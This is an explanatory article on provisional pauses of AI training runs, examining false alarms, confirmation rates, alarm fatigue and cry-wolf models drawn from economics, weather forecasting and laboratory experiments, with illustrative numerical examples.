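# False alarms, alarm fatigue and limits on repeated provisional AI pauses

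## What a provisional AI pause is, and when one counts as a false alarm

An AI developer makes a new model through a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that adjusts the model's internal parameters. A provisional pause is a temporary stop to such a run. Someone with the power to stop it (a government, an international body, an outside auditor or the company's own management) does so on preliminary evidence of danger and checks that evidence during the pause.

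A provisional pause starts from a suspicion about one run, or a group of similar runs, and should end once investigators have settled the suspicion. Much of the public argument about pausing AI concerns a different and far longer measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. That pause could begin without suspicion of a particular run, and no finding about one would end it.

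Unlike a Plan A pause, which happens once, provisional pauses can recur, perhaps several times a year, and some will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each unnecessary pause wastes a developer's time and money, but the harms that build up from one pause to the next are more worrying. People who hear many alarms that need no action may respond more slowly or weakly to the next one (alarm fatigue). They may also stop believing a source whose earlier warnings were false (the cry-wolf effect). Developers may learn to evade the regime, and rivals may learn to use it against each other. How serious these problems become depends partly on how many pauses are false alarms, a term people use for several different things.

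### From trigger to release

The trigger is the finding or event that permits someone to order a pause. In most proposals it is a failed test. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a five-step scheme. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and working on similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on their similar models. During the pause, investigators try to find out why the model failed, while the developer isolates it and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

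Alaga and Schuett suggest that this last threshold might be higher than the one that set off the pause, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests to restart than the ones it failed. This caution is sensible if the danger is real, but it may also make it hard for a developer to release a model that was harmless all along.

Investigators can confirm the danger, clear the run, or run out of time. Confirmation is a later finding, on fuller evidence, that the suspected danger was real. If time runs out, the difference between a renewal and a new pause matters. Suppose a regulator stops a run for 30 days because the half-trained model seems able to help design a pathogen. If the tests are unfinished on day 30 and the regulator extends the pause by another 30 days, that is a renewal, because the same run is still paused over the same suspicion. If instead the tests clear the model,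 training restarts, and two months later the model fails a test of hacking ability, the regulator's next order is a new pause.

If a rule counted only new pauses, a regulator could keep one run paused for a year by renewing the pause. If it counted only renewals, the regulator could let the pause lapse on Friday and order another on Monday. A cooling-off period prevents this by setting a minimum time before anyone may order another pause against the same target on the same ground. A rising standard of proof instead requires stronger evidence for each further pause.

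A pause's length matters most when only one country pauses. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts completely. One 30-day pause would use up little of that time. The same pause with eleven renewals would use up nearly all of it, if it covered all of the leader's frontier work.

### Why acting early guarantees some errors

If a regulator waits for conclusive evidence, the training run that may produce the danger continues, but acting early means relying on weak evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

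Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distrust tests of dangerous capabilities as a trigger, because such tests cannot catch kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. They prefer to act on the amount of computation in a run and use broad capability tests only to adjust the limit over time. Because the tests are imprecise, they want a substantial safety margin even for these adjustments. With this margin, the alarm goes off before the danger point, so it stops some runs that would never have reached that point. A computation limit can also stop runs that would not have become dangerous. Investigators can easily establish that a run exceeded the limit, but the danger is only assumed, so they have no specific suspicion to confirm or dismiss.

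A small example shows how many errors to expect. Say that developers start 100 large training runs a year and 2 of them are dangerous. That share, 2%, is the base rate. A test catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, and every flag leads to a pause. On average, a year then looks like this:

| | Test flags the run | Test passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 1.8 (hits) | 0.2 (misses) | 2 |
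| Safe runs | 4.9 (false alarms) | 93.1 | 98 |
| Total | 6.7 pauses | 93.3 | 100 |

A hit is a dangerous run that the test flags, and a miss is a real danger that sets off no alarm. If investigators always discover the truth, they confirm 1.8 of the roughly 6.7 pauses a year, a confirmation rate of about 27%. In general, the confirmation rate is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), which here is 0.018 / 0.067, where *b* is the base rate of dangerous runs, *h* is the share of dangerous runs caught and *f* is the share of safe runs wrongly flagged.

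So when a test correctly clears 95% of safe runs, 73% of the pauses it triggers are still false alarms. People use "false alarm rate" for both the share of safe runs that are wrongly paused (5%) and the share of pauses that are wrong (73%), so a defender and a critic of the same regime could each honestly quote a different figure. If the pauses are independent of one another, a new regulator with a good test also has roughly a one-in-five chance that its first five pauses are all false alarms.

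The inputs are invented, and the confirmation rate depends heavily on the base rate. The same test has a confirmation rate of 67% when 10 in 100 runs are dangerous, but below 2% when 1 in 1,000 is. Alaga and Schuett expect that the prospect of pauses will push developers to spend more on safety. If they are right, a successful regime would make dangerous runs rarer, so a smaller share of its alarms would be confirmed.

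The regulator can change the threshold, the level of evidence at which a test result counts as a flag. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces flags to 1% of safe runs but also to 60% of dangerous ones. Pauses fall to about 2.2 a year and the confirmation rate rises to 55%. However, misses increase to 0.8 a year, or four in five years, compared with one in five years under the looser threshold. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also call it crucial that no dangerous model slips through. They leave the balance as an open question. Choosing a threshold requires a view on how many needless pauses are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

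Under their scheme, if five developers are each training a similar model, one failed test stops all five runs, so 4.9 false alarms a year would cause about 25 needless stoppages.

### Four outcomes that people call false alarms

The table assumes that investigators know the truth by the end of every pause, but real investigations will be less conclusive. One example is the run discussed earlier, which a regulator stops because the model seems able to help design a pathogen.

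Strictly speaking, a pause is a false alarm only if investigators show that the danger did not exist. They may find, for example, that the test was faulty and scored harmless textbook answers as dangerous.

Tests may also fail to settle whether the model is dangerous. Repeated tests may give mixed results, experts may disagree, and the regulator may eventually let the training run continue. Even clean results would not necessarily end the argument. Scher and colleagues point out that someone may later find a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. Studying the model's inner workings might help, but in 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought such research was too slow to be practical during a pause. A pause that ends without a finding either way is an unconfirmed pause rather than a false alarm, because a lack of proof that the model is dangerous does not prove that it is safe.

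A third possibility is that the danger was real and the developer removed it during the pause. If investigators established the danger first, the pause counts as confirmed, however safe the model is afterwards. If the developer retrained the model before anyone had finished checking, the original danger may be impossible to verify, and the pause counts as unconfirmed. This is awkward for the regulator, because critics can then cite the safe model as evidence that the pause was unnecessary. The five-step scheme makes this problem more likely because analysis and repair happen during the same pause. A saved copy of the model from the day of the trigger would let investigators finish their work later. Scher and colleagues' draft would require governments to hand over such copies on request, although it does not mention using them for this purpose.

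Finally, the alarm may have been dishonest. A harassing pause request is one made mainly to delay or burden a rival, whatever the evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a leading developer might trigger pauses to hold competitors back, and that one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. They propose open testing and protection for whistleblowers, reasoning that such a fraud would need several teams and that somebody would talk. But even a purely malicious competitor could turn out to be right about the model's danger, and the pause would then be a hit.

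These distinctions affect the measured false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, the test catches 1.8 dangerous runs each year. If developers repair half of them before investigators reach a finding, the official confirmation rate drops from 27% to about 13%, even though the test is just as accurate and the regime has prevented just as much harm. Counting every unconfirmed pause as a false alarm would then give a false-alarm rate of about 87%, when the true rate is still 73%.

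### How existing proposals treat repetition

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause "whenever, and each time" a model fails, and later pauses are no harder to order than the first. The scheme sets no maximum length, renewal procedure or required gap between pauses. In the weakest of its four versions, pausing is voluntary and developers decide how long to stop, though they may face public pressure. In the other three, they wait for a collective decision, an auditor or a regulator before resuming.

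The paper acknowledges the cumulative risk under the heading "Wolf cries", where it says the scheme might make people take justified warnings less seriously. It cites the backlash against the 2023 open letter that called for a general pause on giant AI experiments. It responds that early warnings may be justified as preparation for later models, which is true but doesn't protect the credibility of the person giving them. It also raises the opposite concern, that public pressure on developers could fade if pauses are too rare. There was no evidence on either point in 2023, and the paper said that even its case for the scheme's benefits rested only on plausibility.

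The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. If monitoring of an approved run finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, an international technical body may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it "deems it safe" to proceed. The article on training sets no time limit for such an order, so there is no rule for renewing one. There is also no rule about a second pause on the same run.

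The drafters had thought about such limits. Emergency changes to the computation thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves them. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council agrees to change the number. The commentary also warns that overzealous actors might impose misguided restrictions for little benefit. The drafters may have chosen not to limit pauses because they fear human extinction. Under a time limit, a paused run would restart when the limit expired, even if nobody had cleared it.

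The draft limits pauses mainly by letting the United States and China, the council's first two members, each veto any decision of the technical body. A pause on an American or Chinese run would presumably last only as long as both governments tolerated it, while a developer in a third country would have no such protection. The dispute procedure allows 36 hours for a reply and 5 days for an explanation, but those deadlines bind the government that receives a complaint, not the technical body that ordered the pause.

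*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a workshop paper from July, comes closest to a rule on renewal, but it concerns a general limit on computation, not pauses of single runs. Finke recommends a 5-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the 5 years, they could extend the agreement by 2 years or end it. A country could leave on 4 months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The recommendation does not cover a second extension or how often anyone may stop a particular run.

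Finke's reasoning about fixed time limits applies to short pauses better than the numbers do. A fixed limit is easy to verify but tracks the actual level of risk poorly. Developers who expect no renewal can use the time to prepare to speed up, and lobbyists can organize around the expiry date. Finke also warns that if relaxing the limits depends on a period without AI incidents, someone who wants to keep them could cause one. A rival who wanted a provisional pause renewed would be similarly tempted.

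No international pause regime is in force as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and in July 2026 Finke said efforts towards an agreement were still at a very early stage. Companies can stop their own work, as OpenAI did in 2026, and a domestic law like the AI Kill Switch Act would not be an agreement between states.

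The closest arrangement between governments to a provisional pause is one that the United States and China announced in late September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The terms quoted by ChinaTechNews.com give neither country the power to stop a training run. There is therefore no record of internationally ordered pauses from which to calculate a real confirmation rate.

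## What mathematical models predict about repeated false alarms

No international body has yet ordered a provisional AI pause, so predictions about a long series of pauses rest partly on theory. Economists, weather forecasters and AI researchers have modelled what happens when a source gives many warnings and most prove unnecessary. Their advice conflicts, mainly because they make different assumptions about why people stop responding.

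### When a false alarm is worth its cost

The simplest model leaves out people's reactions to earlier alarms. Suppose that acting on an alarm costs *C*, that a disaster costs *L*, and that acting always prevents the disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so people should act whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* (2026), an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, applies this reasoning to a disaster 100 times as costly as an alarm. Preventing one disaster then justifies up to 99 false alarms, because 100 alarms cost as much as one disaster. A regulator who followed this rule would pause a training run given a 2% chance of disaster, even though 49 in 50 such pauses would be unnecessary.

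The essay's author complains that people treat even one unfulfilled warning as shameful, which discourages anyone who sees a real but unlikely danger from speaking up. That may be true, but the sum assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm destroys a fixed share of people's remaining willingness to respond, and that an alarm costs nothing when everyone ignores it. For the same disaster, the numbers become:

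| Willingness lost with each false alarm | Chance of a response after 99 false alarms | Most false alarms that one real alarm can justify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 68 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 34 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 22 |

Even in the bottom row, one real alarm offsets the losses from 22 false ones, so there is still a case for acting on weak evidence. But each alarm may also weaken the response to later, better-founded ones. An alarm is therefore worth raising only if *pL* − *C* is greater than (1 − *p*)*dV*, where *d* is the share of people's willingness to respond that a false alarm destroys and *V* is the value later alarms would have if that willingness were intact.

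For example, suppose a regulator examines 20 runs that each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, then one with a 50% chance. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 100, each of the first 20 pauses has an average net benefit of 1 on its own, and the last has 49. If each false alarm removes 5% of people's remaining willingness to respond, pausing all 21 runs has an average net benefit of about 31, while pausing only the last has 49. The two policies are equally good when each false alarm removes about 2.1%. The regulator therefore needs to know how fast people stop responding, as well as the harm from a pause and the chance of disaster.

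A government can enforce a pause without the developer's agreement, but it still depends on developers to report their test results honestly and on politicians to keep the regime in place. False alarms could make both less likely.

### Warning less often to keep people's attention

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this kind of reaction to the standard cost model for weather warnings. They begin with Aesop's fable, in which villagers run to help a shepherd boy two or three times, find no wolf and then ignore him when one comes. They price the villagers' wasted hour at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. At those prices, the boy should shout if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and the villagers should tolerate up to nine false alarms in ten. Real people may be no more patient than the villagers, so a forecaster who wants to reduce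 losses has to allow for their impatience.

In the model, a forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds a threshold *w*, and a share *q* of people comply. The forecasts are reliable, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The simplest version treats all forecast probabilities as equally common and sets *q* equal to *w*, so a forecaster who warns at 20% gets 20% compliance and one who warns at 70% gets 70%. If *c* is the ratio *C*/*L*, the threshold that minimises average cost is

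*w* = 2*c*/3 + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)/3

When acting causes a much smaller loss than the disaster would, the best threshold is about 58%. With full compliance, it would be *c* itself. For a disaster that causes 100 times the loss of an alarm, the cry-wolf effect therefore raises the best threshold from 1% to about 58%.

With a warning threshold of 58%, a third of disasters arrive without a warning and 42% of people ignore the warnings they get, so the system prevents only about 38% of losses. A 1% threshold does far worse because only 1% of people act on the warnings, even though nearly every disaster comes with one.

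This version assumes people are extremely intolerant of false alarms. At the 1% threshold, about half of all warnings are correct, yet 99% of people ignore them. Roulston and Smith therefore try a more flexible rule, *q* = *w*<sup>λ</sup>, in which a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With λ at 0.2 and the same cost ratio, the best threshold is about 30%. Moving to it from 1% increases compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by more than half.

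Such large savings require a forecaster who can often be confident. If high probabilities are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold saves less than 5%, because users respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give. A regulator who acts early on preliminary evidence is probably in this position and would gain little by waiting for stronger evidence.

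People in this model also respond to the forecaster's general threshold for issuing warnings, regardless of recent false alarms. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that compliance may depend on recent false alarms and on what the neighbours do, in which case the best threshold would keep changing. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let users decide, because every yes-or-no warning relies on a hidden guess about users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. A regulator can publish the probability behind an AI pause, but someone still has to decide whether to stop the training run.

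### How much trust a listener should lose

Roulston and Smith assume a rate of compliance. A careful listener would instead treat each outcome as evidence about the source and revise their trust by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A beta distribution can represent this trust. A listener with a Beta(4,1) prior starts as if the source had already given four true warnings and one false one, and so expects 4/5 of its warnings to be true. Each new outcome adds one to the relevant count, so trust falls to 4/6 after one false alarm, 4/7 after two and 4/8 after three.

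A listener with more experience of the source would react less to false alarms. Someone who starts with the equivalent of 40 true warnings and 10 false ones also has a trust of 80%, but three false alarms reduce it only to 75%. The first few pauses are therefore especially risky for a new regulator's reputation.

Still, a warning trusted at only 1/2 is worth heeding when the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the alarm. The Beta(4,1) listener would need 396 false alarms in a row before their trust fell below the 1% threshold. A developer may have a very different threshold, because it bears most of the cost of a pause and would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. If it cooperates willingly only when the danger is more likely than not, it will stop after the third false alarm. Developers could therefore turn against a regime quickly even if they read the evidence correctly,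 and a regulator who wanted to keep their cooperation might do better to compensate them than to argue with them.

How much trust a listener loses also depends heavily on what they expected. The Beta(4,1) listener gave three false alarms in a row only about a 3% chance, so they come as a shock. But the regulator might have announced beforehand that investigators would confirm only 27% of pauses, the rate in the earlier example of 100 training runs. A listener who believed this would give three false alarms in a row a 0.73³, or about 39%, chance and would have little reason to lose trust when they happened.

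The announcement protects a bad regulator only for a time. Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the 27% figure is right and sees a 10% chance that the test flags runs at random, in which case only 2% of pauses would find a real danger. Three false alarms in a row reduce the listener's confidence in the 27% figure from 90% to 79%, and ten reduce it to 32%. At the example's rate of 6.7 pauses a year, ten pauses would take about 18 months.

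The lower the announced probability, the more warnings it takes to check it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers find none and call him an alarmist. This is unfair, because he expected no wolf 19 times out of 20. But if his estimates were badly inflated, the villagers would take a long time to find out. Even if his estimates are accurate, he has a better than 5% chance of giving 58 such warnings in a row without a wolf, while a regulator who accurately announces 27% has less than a 5% chance of ten failed warnings in a row. The essay on worldspiritsockpuppet raises the same difficulty and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, so that alarmists cannot excuse any number of failed warnings by saying that each predicted only a small chance of danger.

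For this to work with pauses, the announced rate has to match the rate the public will later see. If early repairs cut the confirmation rate from 27% to 13%, as in the earlier example, people who expected 27% would conclude that the regulator had exaggerated. The regulator should therefore announce 13% and explain separately how many real dangers it expects to go unconfirmed.

### When listeners doubt the source's motives

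False alarms can result from bad luck or a poor test, but they can also be deliberate. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through conduct. Even an adviser who means harm therefore has a reason to give accurate information at first, because each piece of good advice adds to the adviser's credibility. The adviser betrays the listener once doing so is worth more than remaining credible. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in this line of work usually build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it.

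A good record is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A developer that has given several accurate warnings about small projects could be saving its credibility for a false warning about a rival's most important run. Counting past false alarms would not reveal this plan, because the developer would not have raised any yet.

In Sobel's model, the adviser knows the truth, so a listener who discovers a false statement can conclude that the adviser is dishonest. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extended the model to advisers with imperfect information. Honest advisers can then make mistakes, and a dishonest one can mislead people repeatedly by passing off lies as mistakes, because they can never be sure which they were. This version fits provisional pauses better, since they rest on preliminary evidence. It implies that people should be slow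 to accuse a regulator of bad faith over one false alarm, but also that they will struggle to prove that a pause request was harassment. For financial insiders, Benabou and Laroque concluded that it may be necessary to restrict trading where outsiders cannot easily verify the truth. The equivalent for AI would be to exclude developers who profit from a rival's pause from the decision to order it.

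A source can be useful without being fully honest. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) gives the example of a health agency that monitors an infectious disease. The agency always wants people to take precautions, but people want to take them only when the risk is high. After each period, people learn whether the risk was high. If it is high in a share *m* of periods, people will follow an agency that warns in every high-risk period and in a share of low-risk periods smaller than *m*/(1 − *m*). For instance, if the risk is high in one period in five, the agency can issue false warnings in almost a quarter of the other periods and people will still follow its advice.

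By this formula, people would ignore the pauses in the 100-run example. With 2% of runs dangerous, the regulator could wrongly flag only about 2% of safe runs before people stopped heeding its warnings, but its test wrongly flags 5%. The limit is this strict because people in the model mind needless precautions as much as missed danger, so they act only on warnings that are more likely right than wrong. If a disaster were 100 times as harmful as a pause, a confirmation rate of 27% would be more than enough to justify pausing.

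Mathevet and colleagues also find that an agency with a very high reputation exploits it by warning in every period, because more honesty would gain it little. People still believe the warnings. If this applies to pauses, the public should watch a regulator most closely after a long run of successes.

### How fear of punishment makes alarms uninformative

Alarms can become useless even when sources are honest and listeners understand them perfectly. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how this could happen when banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank can file a report or stay silent, but cannot convey how strong its suspicion is. The government uses the reports to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank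 failed to report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

If fines are low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. If they are moderate, it monitors and reports only suspicious transactions. If they are very high, it reports everything, because even an innocent-looking transaction might be criminal. Suppose that one transaction in ten is criminal and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Under moderate fines, a reported transaction has a 50% chance of being criminal and an unreported one about a 1% chance, so investigators can focus on the reported ones. Under very high fines, investigators learn nothing from the reports, because every transaction is reported and each still has the 10% chance of being criminal that it had before.

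As fines for not reporting increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they would have been with no reports. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising tax rates eventually reduces revenue. He proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. He also finds that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more anyway, which already makes a bank that stays silent more likely to be fined.

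An AI auditor could be in the same position as the bank if the law punished it only for passing a dangerous run. If it flagged all 100 runs in the earlier example, it would never miss a dangerous one, but a flagged run would have only a 2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 27% under the original test. A regulator who raised the auditor's penalties after a missed danger could make matters worse.

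The evidence from banking is mixed. In a 2006 draft, Takáts reported that fines by FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that US deposit-taking institutions filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the theory, but it covers one country over a few years in which much else about law enforcement changed. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Takáts could reply that penalties in Italy had not yet reached the level beyond which reports become less useful. Since nobody knows that level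 in advance, a regulator cannot use the model to decide how large a penalty is too large.

### Warnings between rivals

An AI developer has a further reason to discount a warning if it comes from a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both set their thresholds for action too high because they fear falling behind, so they fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. The paper's term for this is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its current state after conditions change). A laboratory may also disclose evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe, which leads its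 rival to distrust any evidence it shares.

Selective disclosure can make a warning much weaker evidence of danger. In the 100-run example, one failed test means a 27% chance of danger. Suppose a laboratory runs five independent tests of that quality and publishes only the failures. A safe model has a 23% chance of failing at least one, so a published failure means only about an 8% chance of danger. A rival who suspects this practice will discount the warning even if every published result is accurate. The ICML paper concludes that warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify the evidence independently.

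*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that solution has worked, so nobody disputes the evidence a laboratory publishes. Outsiders use the evidence to reduce the danger, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a rival also takes the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead. If catching up is valuable enough, the rival speeds up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold their findings more often.

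In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and a public warning has a 61% chance of making the rival speed up. Warnings still reduce the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. If the government offers a larger reward for publishing, laboratories issue more warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one, and accidents become 0.077 points more likely than with no warnings. Adding a confidential channel to the original arrangement cuts the rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning to 8%, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points.

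The ICML paper and Ding's model therefore have different implications for how much a rival should see. In the ICML model, the danger is that the rival disbelieves the warning, so access to the evidence helps. In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning completely, and the danger is that it also learns about the laboratory's progress. An independent inspector might address both dangers by verifying the evidence and telling the rival as little as possible about that progress. Because the danger in Ding's model also depends on the rival being free to speed up, it would be serious if one country paused alone, but much less so under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers of similar models stop together.

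Even a real accident might not lead AI developers to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the players more pessimistic about the damage AI could do, but it does not change the reward for being first. The disaster slows the race only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for harm. On this model, a confirmed pause would not by itself make developers more cautious, even if it improved the regulator's reputation.

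### Whether a regulator should order fewer pauses

Under Roulston and Smith's model, a regulator should order fewer pauses if people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. Takáts also recommends fewer alarms, but by reducing the penalties for a miss, because in his model the government understands the reports perfectly and banks file too many out of fear of those penalties. In Sobel's model, the listener cares about the speaker's motives, so ordering fewer pauses would not help a regulator whom developers suspected of favouring a competitor. A Bayesian listener would not object to frequent false alarms if the regulator had correctly predicted how often they would occur.

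Which of the two tests in the 100-run example is better depends on how often people comply with their alarms. If a disaster does 100 times as much harm as a pause and everyone always complies, the looser test (1.8 dangerous runs caught and 6.7 pauses a year) has a yearly net benefit of about 173 times the harm of one pause, and the stricter test (1.2 caught and 2.2 pauses) about 118 times. The looser test is still better as long as people respond to its alarms at least 68% as often as to the stricter test's.

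This figure hardly changes if the disaster is worse. Even if the disaster did a million times as much harm as a pause, the looser test would still need a response about 67% as strong as the stricter test's, because it catches only one and a half times as many dangerous runs. Someone who fears human extinction therefore has as much reason to worry about alarm fatigue as someone who fears a less severe accident.

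If the share of people who responded equaled the confirmation rate (27% for the looser test and 55% for the stricter one), the stricter test would do better, by about 65 to 47. If false alarms had only a slight effect on people's responses, the looser test would do much better. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance rule for illustration and described the real relationship as poorly understood.

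## Laboratory experiments on repeated false alarms

Experiments can measure how much false alarms weaken people's responses, because the researcher decides how many alarms will be false. Outside the laboratory, false alarms tend to come with other problems. A nurse on a ward with many false alarms may respond slowly because the ward is also short of staff. If researchers give one group of volunteers a less reliable alarm and otherwise treat everyone alike, the alarm's lower reliability is the most likely cause of any difference between the groups.

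The psychologist Breznitz described an early series of false-alarm experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants were told to expect an electric shock, which the researchers then cancelled before presenting a second, similar threat. The cancellation had fairly strong and reliable effects on participants' fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one version, participants had three minutes of warning, but most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the warning began. If developers behave in the same way, they will decide how seriously to take a pause when the regulator announces it, before investigators have found anything more, so their opinion of earlier pauses could matter a great deal.

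### How often people respond

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students at the University of Central Florida received alarms while working on other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none. More urgent alarms changed the response rate only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the same pattern in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

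Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because either ignoring every alarm or responding to every alarm does at least as well as responding to some at random. If a quarter of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter makes the right choice about 63% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a missed danger is much worse than a wasted response, it is better to respond to every alarm.

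Yet in the example of 100 training runs, the stricter test did better when people behaved in almost exactly this way. If developers and politicians treated pauses as these students treated alarms, a regulator should accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

### When people can check the alarm

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested automated aids whose alarms people could check for themselves. Thirty-two University of Illinois students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored rounds. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that made 32 errors each, all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other.

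The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms, of which 40 (56%) were true. They responded to 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, because they could look at the gauge before deciding. Under probability matching, they would have responded to only about 56% of the true alarms. Looking at the gauge slowed them down, and they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect aid.

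Four other experiments, with 256 participants in total, more directly tested the value of checking alarms. When participants had no way to check and at most half of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. This fell greatly when they could get information about whether each alarm was valid.

This is partly good news for a pause regime. Governments and AI companies can investigate a warning much more thoroughly than a student can by reading a gauge, so they may be less likely to ignore an alarm completely. But a provisional pause requires developers to stop the run first and check the warning afterwards. After several false alarms, a developer might insist on checking first and continue the run in the meantime. A regulator who looked only at whether developers eventually complied would miss this form of alarm fatigue.

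Dixon and colleagues also compared false alarms with misses, and found that an aid that gave many false alarms was worse than no aid. Participants with that aid took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, against 0.88 seconds with an aid that missed failures and 0.82 seconds with no aid. They were also significantly worse than both other groups at telling failures from normal readings.

More surprisingly, the false alarms also affected what people did when the aid was silent. The researchers had told participants which kind of error to expect, so this group had good reason to believe that silence meant safety. Yet before any alarm sounded, they followed the moving target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Similarly, an AI regulator that wrongly stops many safe runs might lose credibility both when it stops a run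 and when it clears one.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses, but that conclusion should not be applied to training runs. In the experiment, a miss had no worse consequences than a false alarm, and participants caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed because they could see the gauge. Nobody could count on noticing a dangerous run that easily after it had passed the test. The groups also had only about eight people each, and the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms while the group with misses heard 8. The researchers acknowledged that the interruptions themselves may have caused some of the harm.

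False alarms do not always reduce trust. In a mine-detection task where people received advice from both a person and an automated aid, the aid's false-alarm rate made no difference to their trust in it.

### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

Roulston and Smith's model implies that a forecaster can gain compliance by warning less often. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this against the simpler approach of telling people the probability behind each warning.

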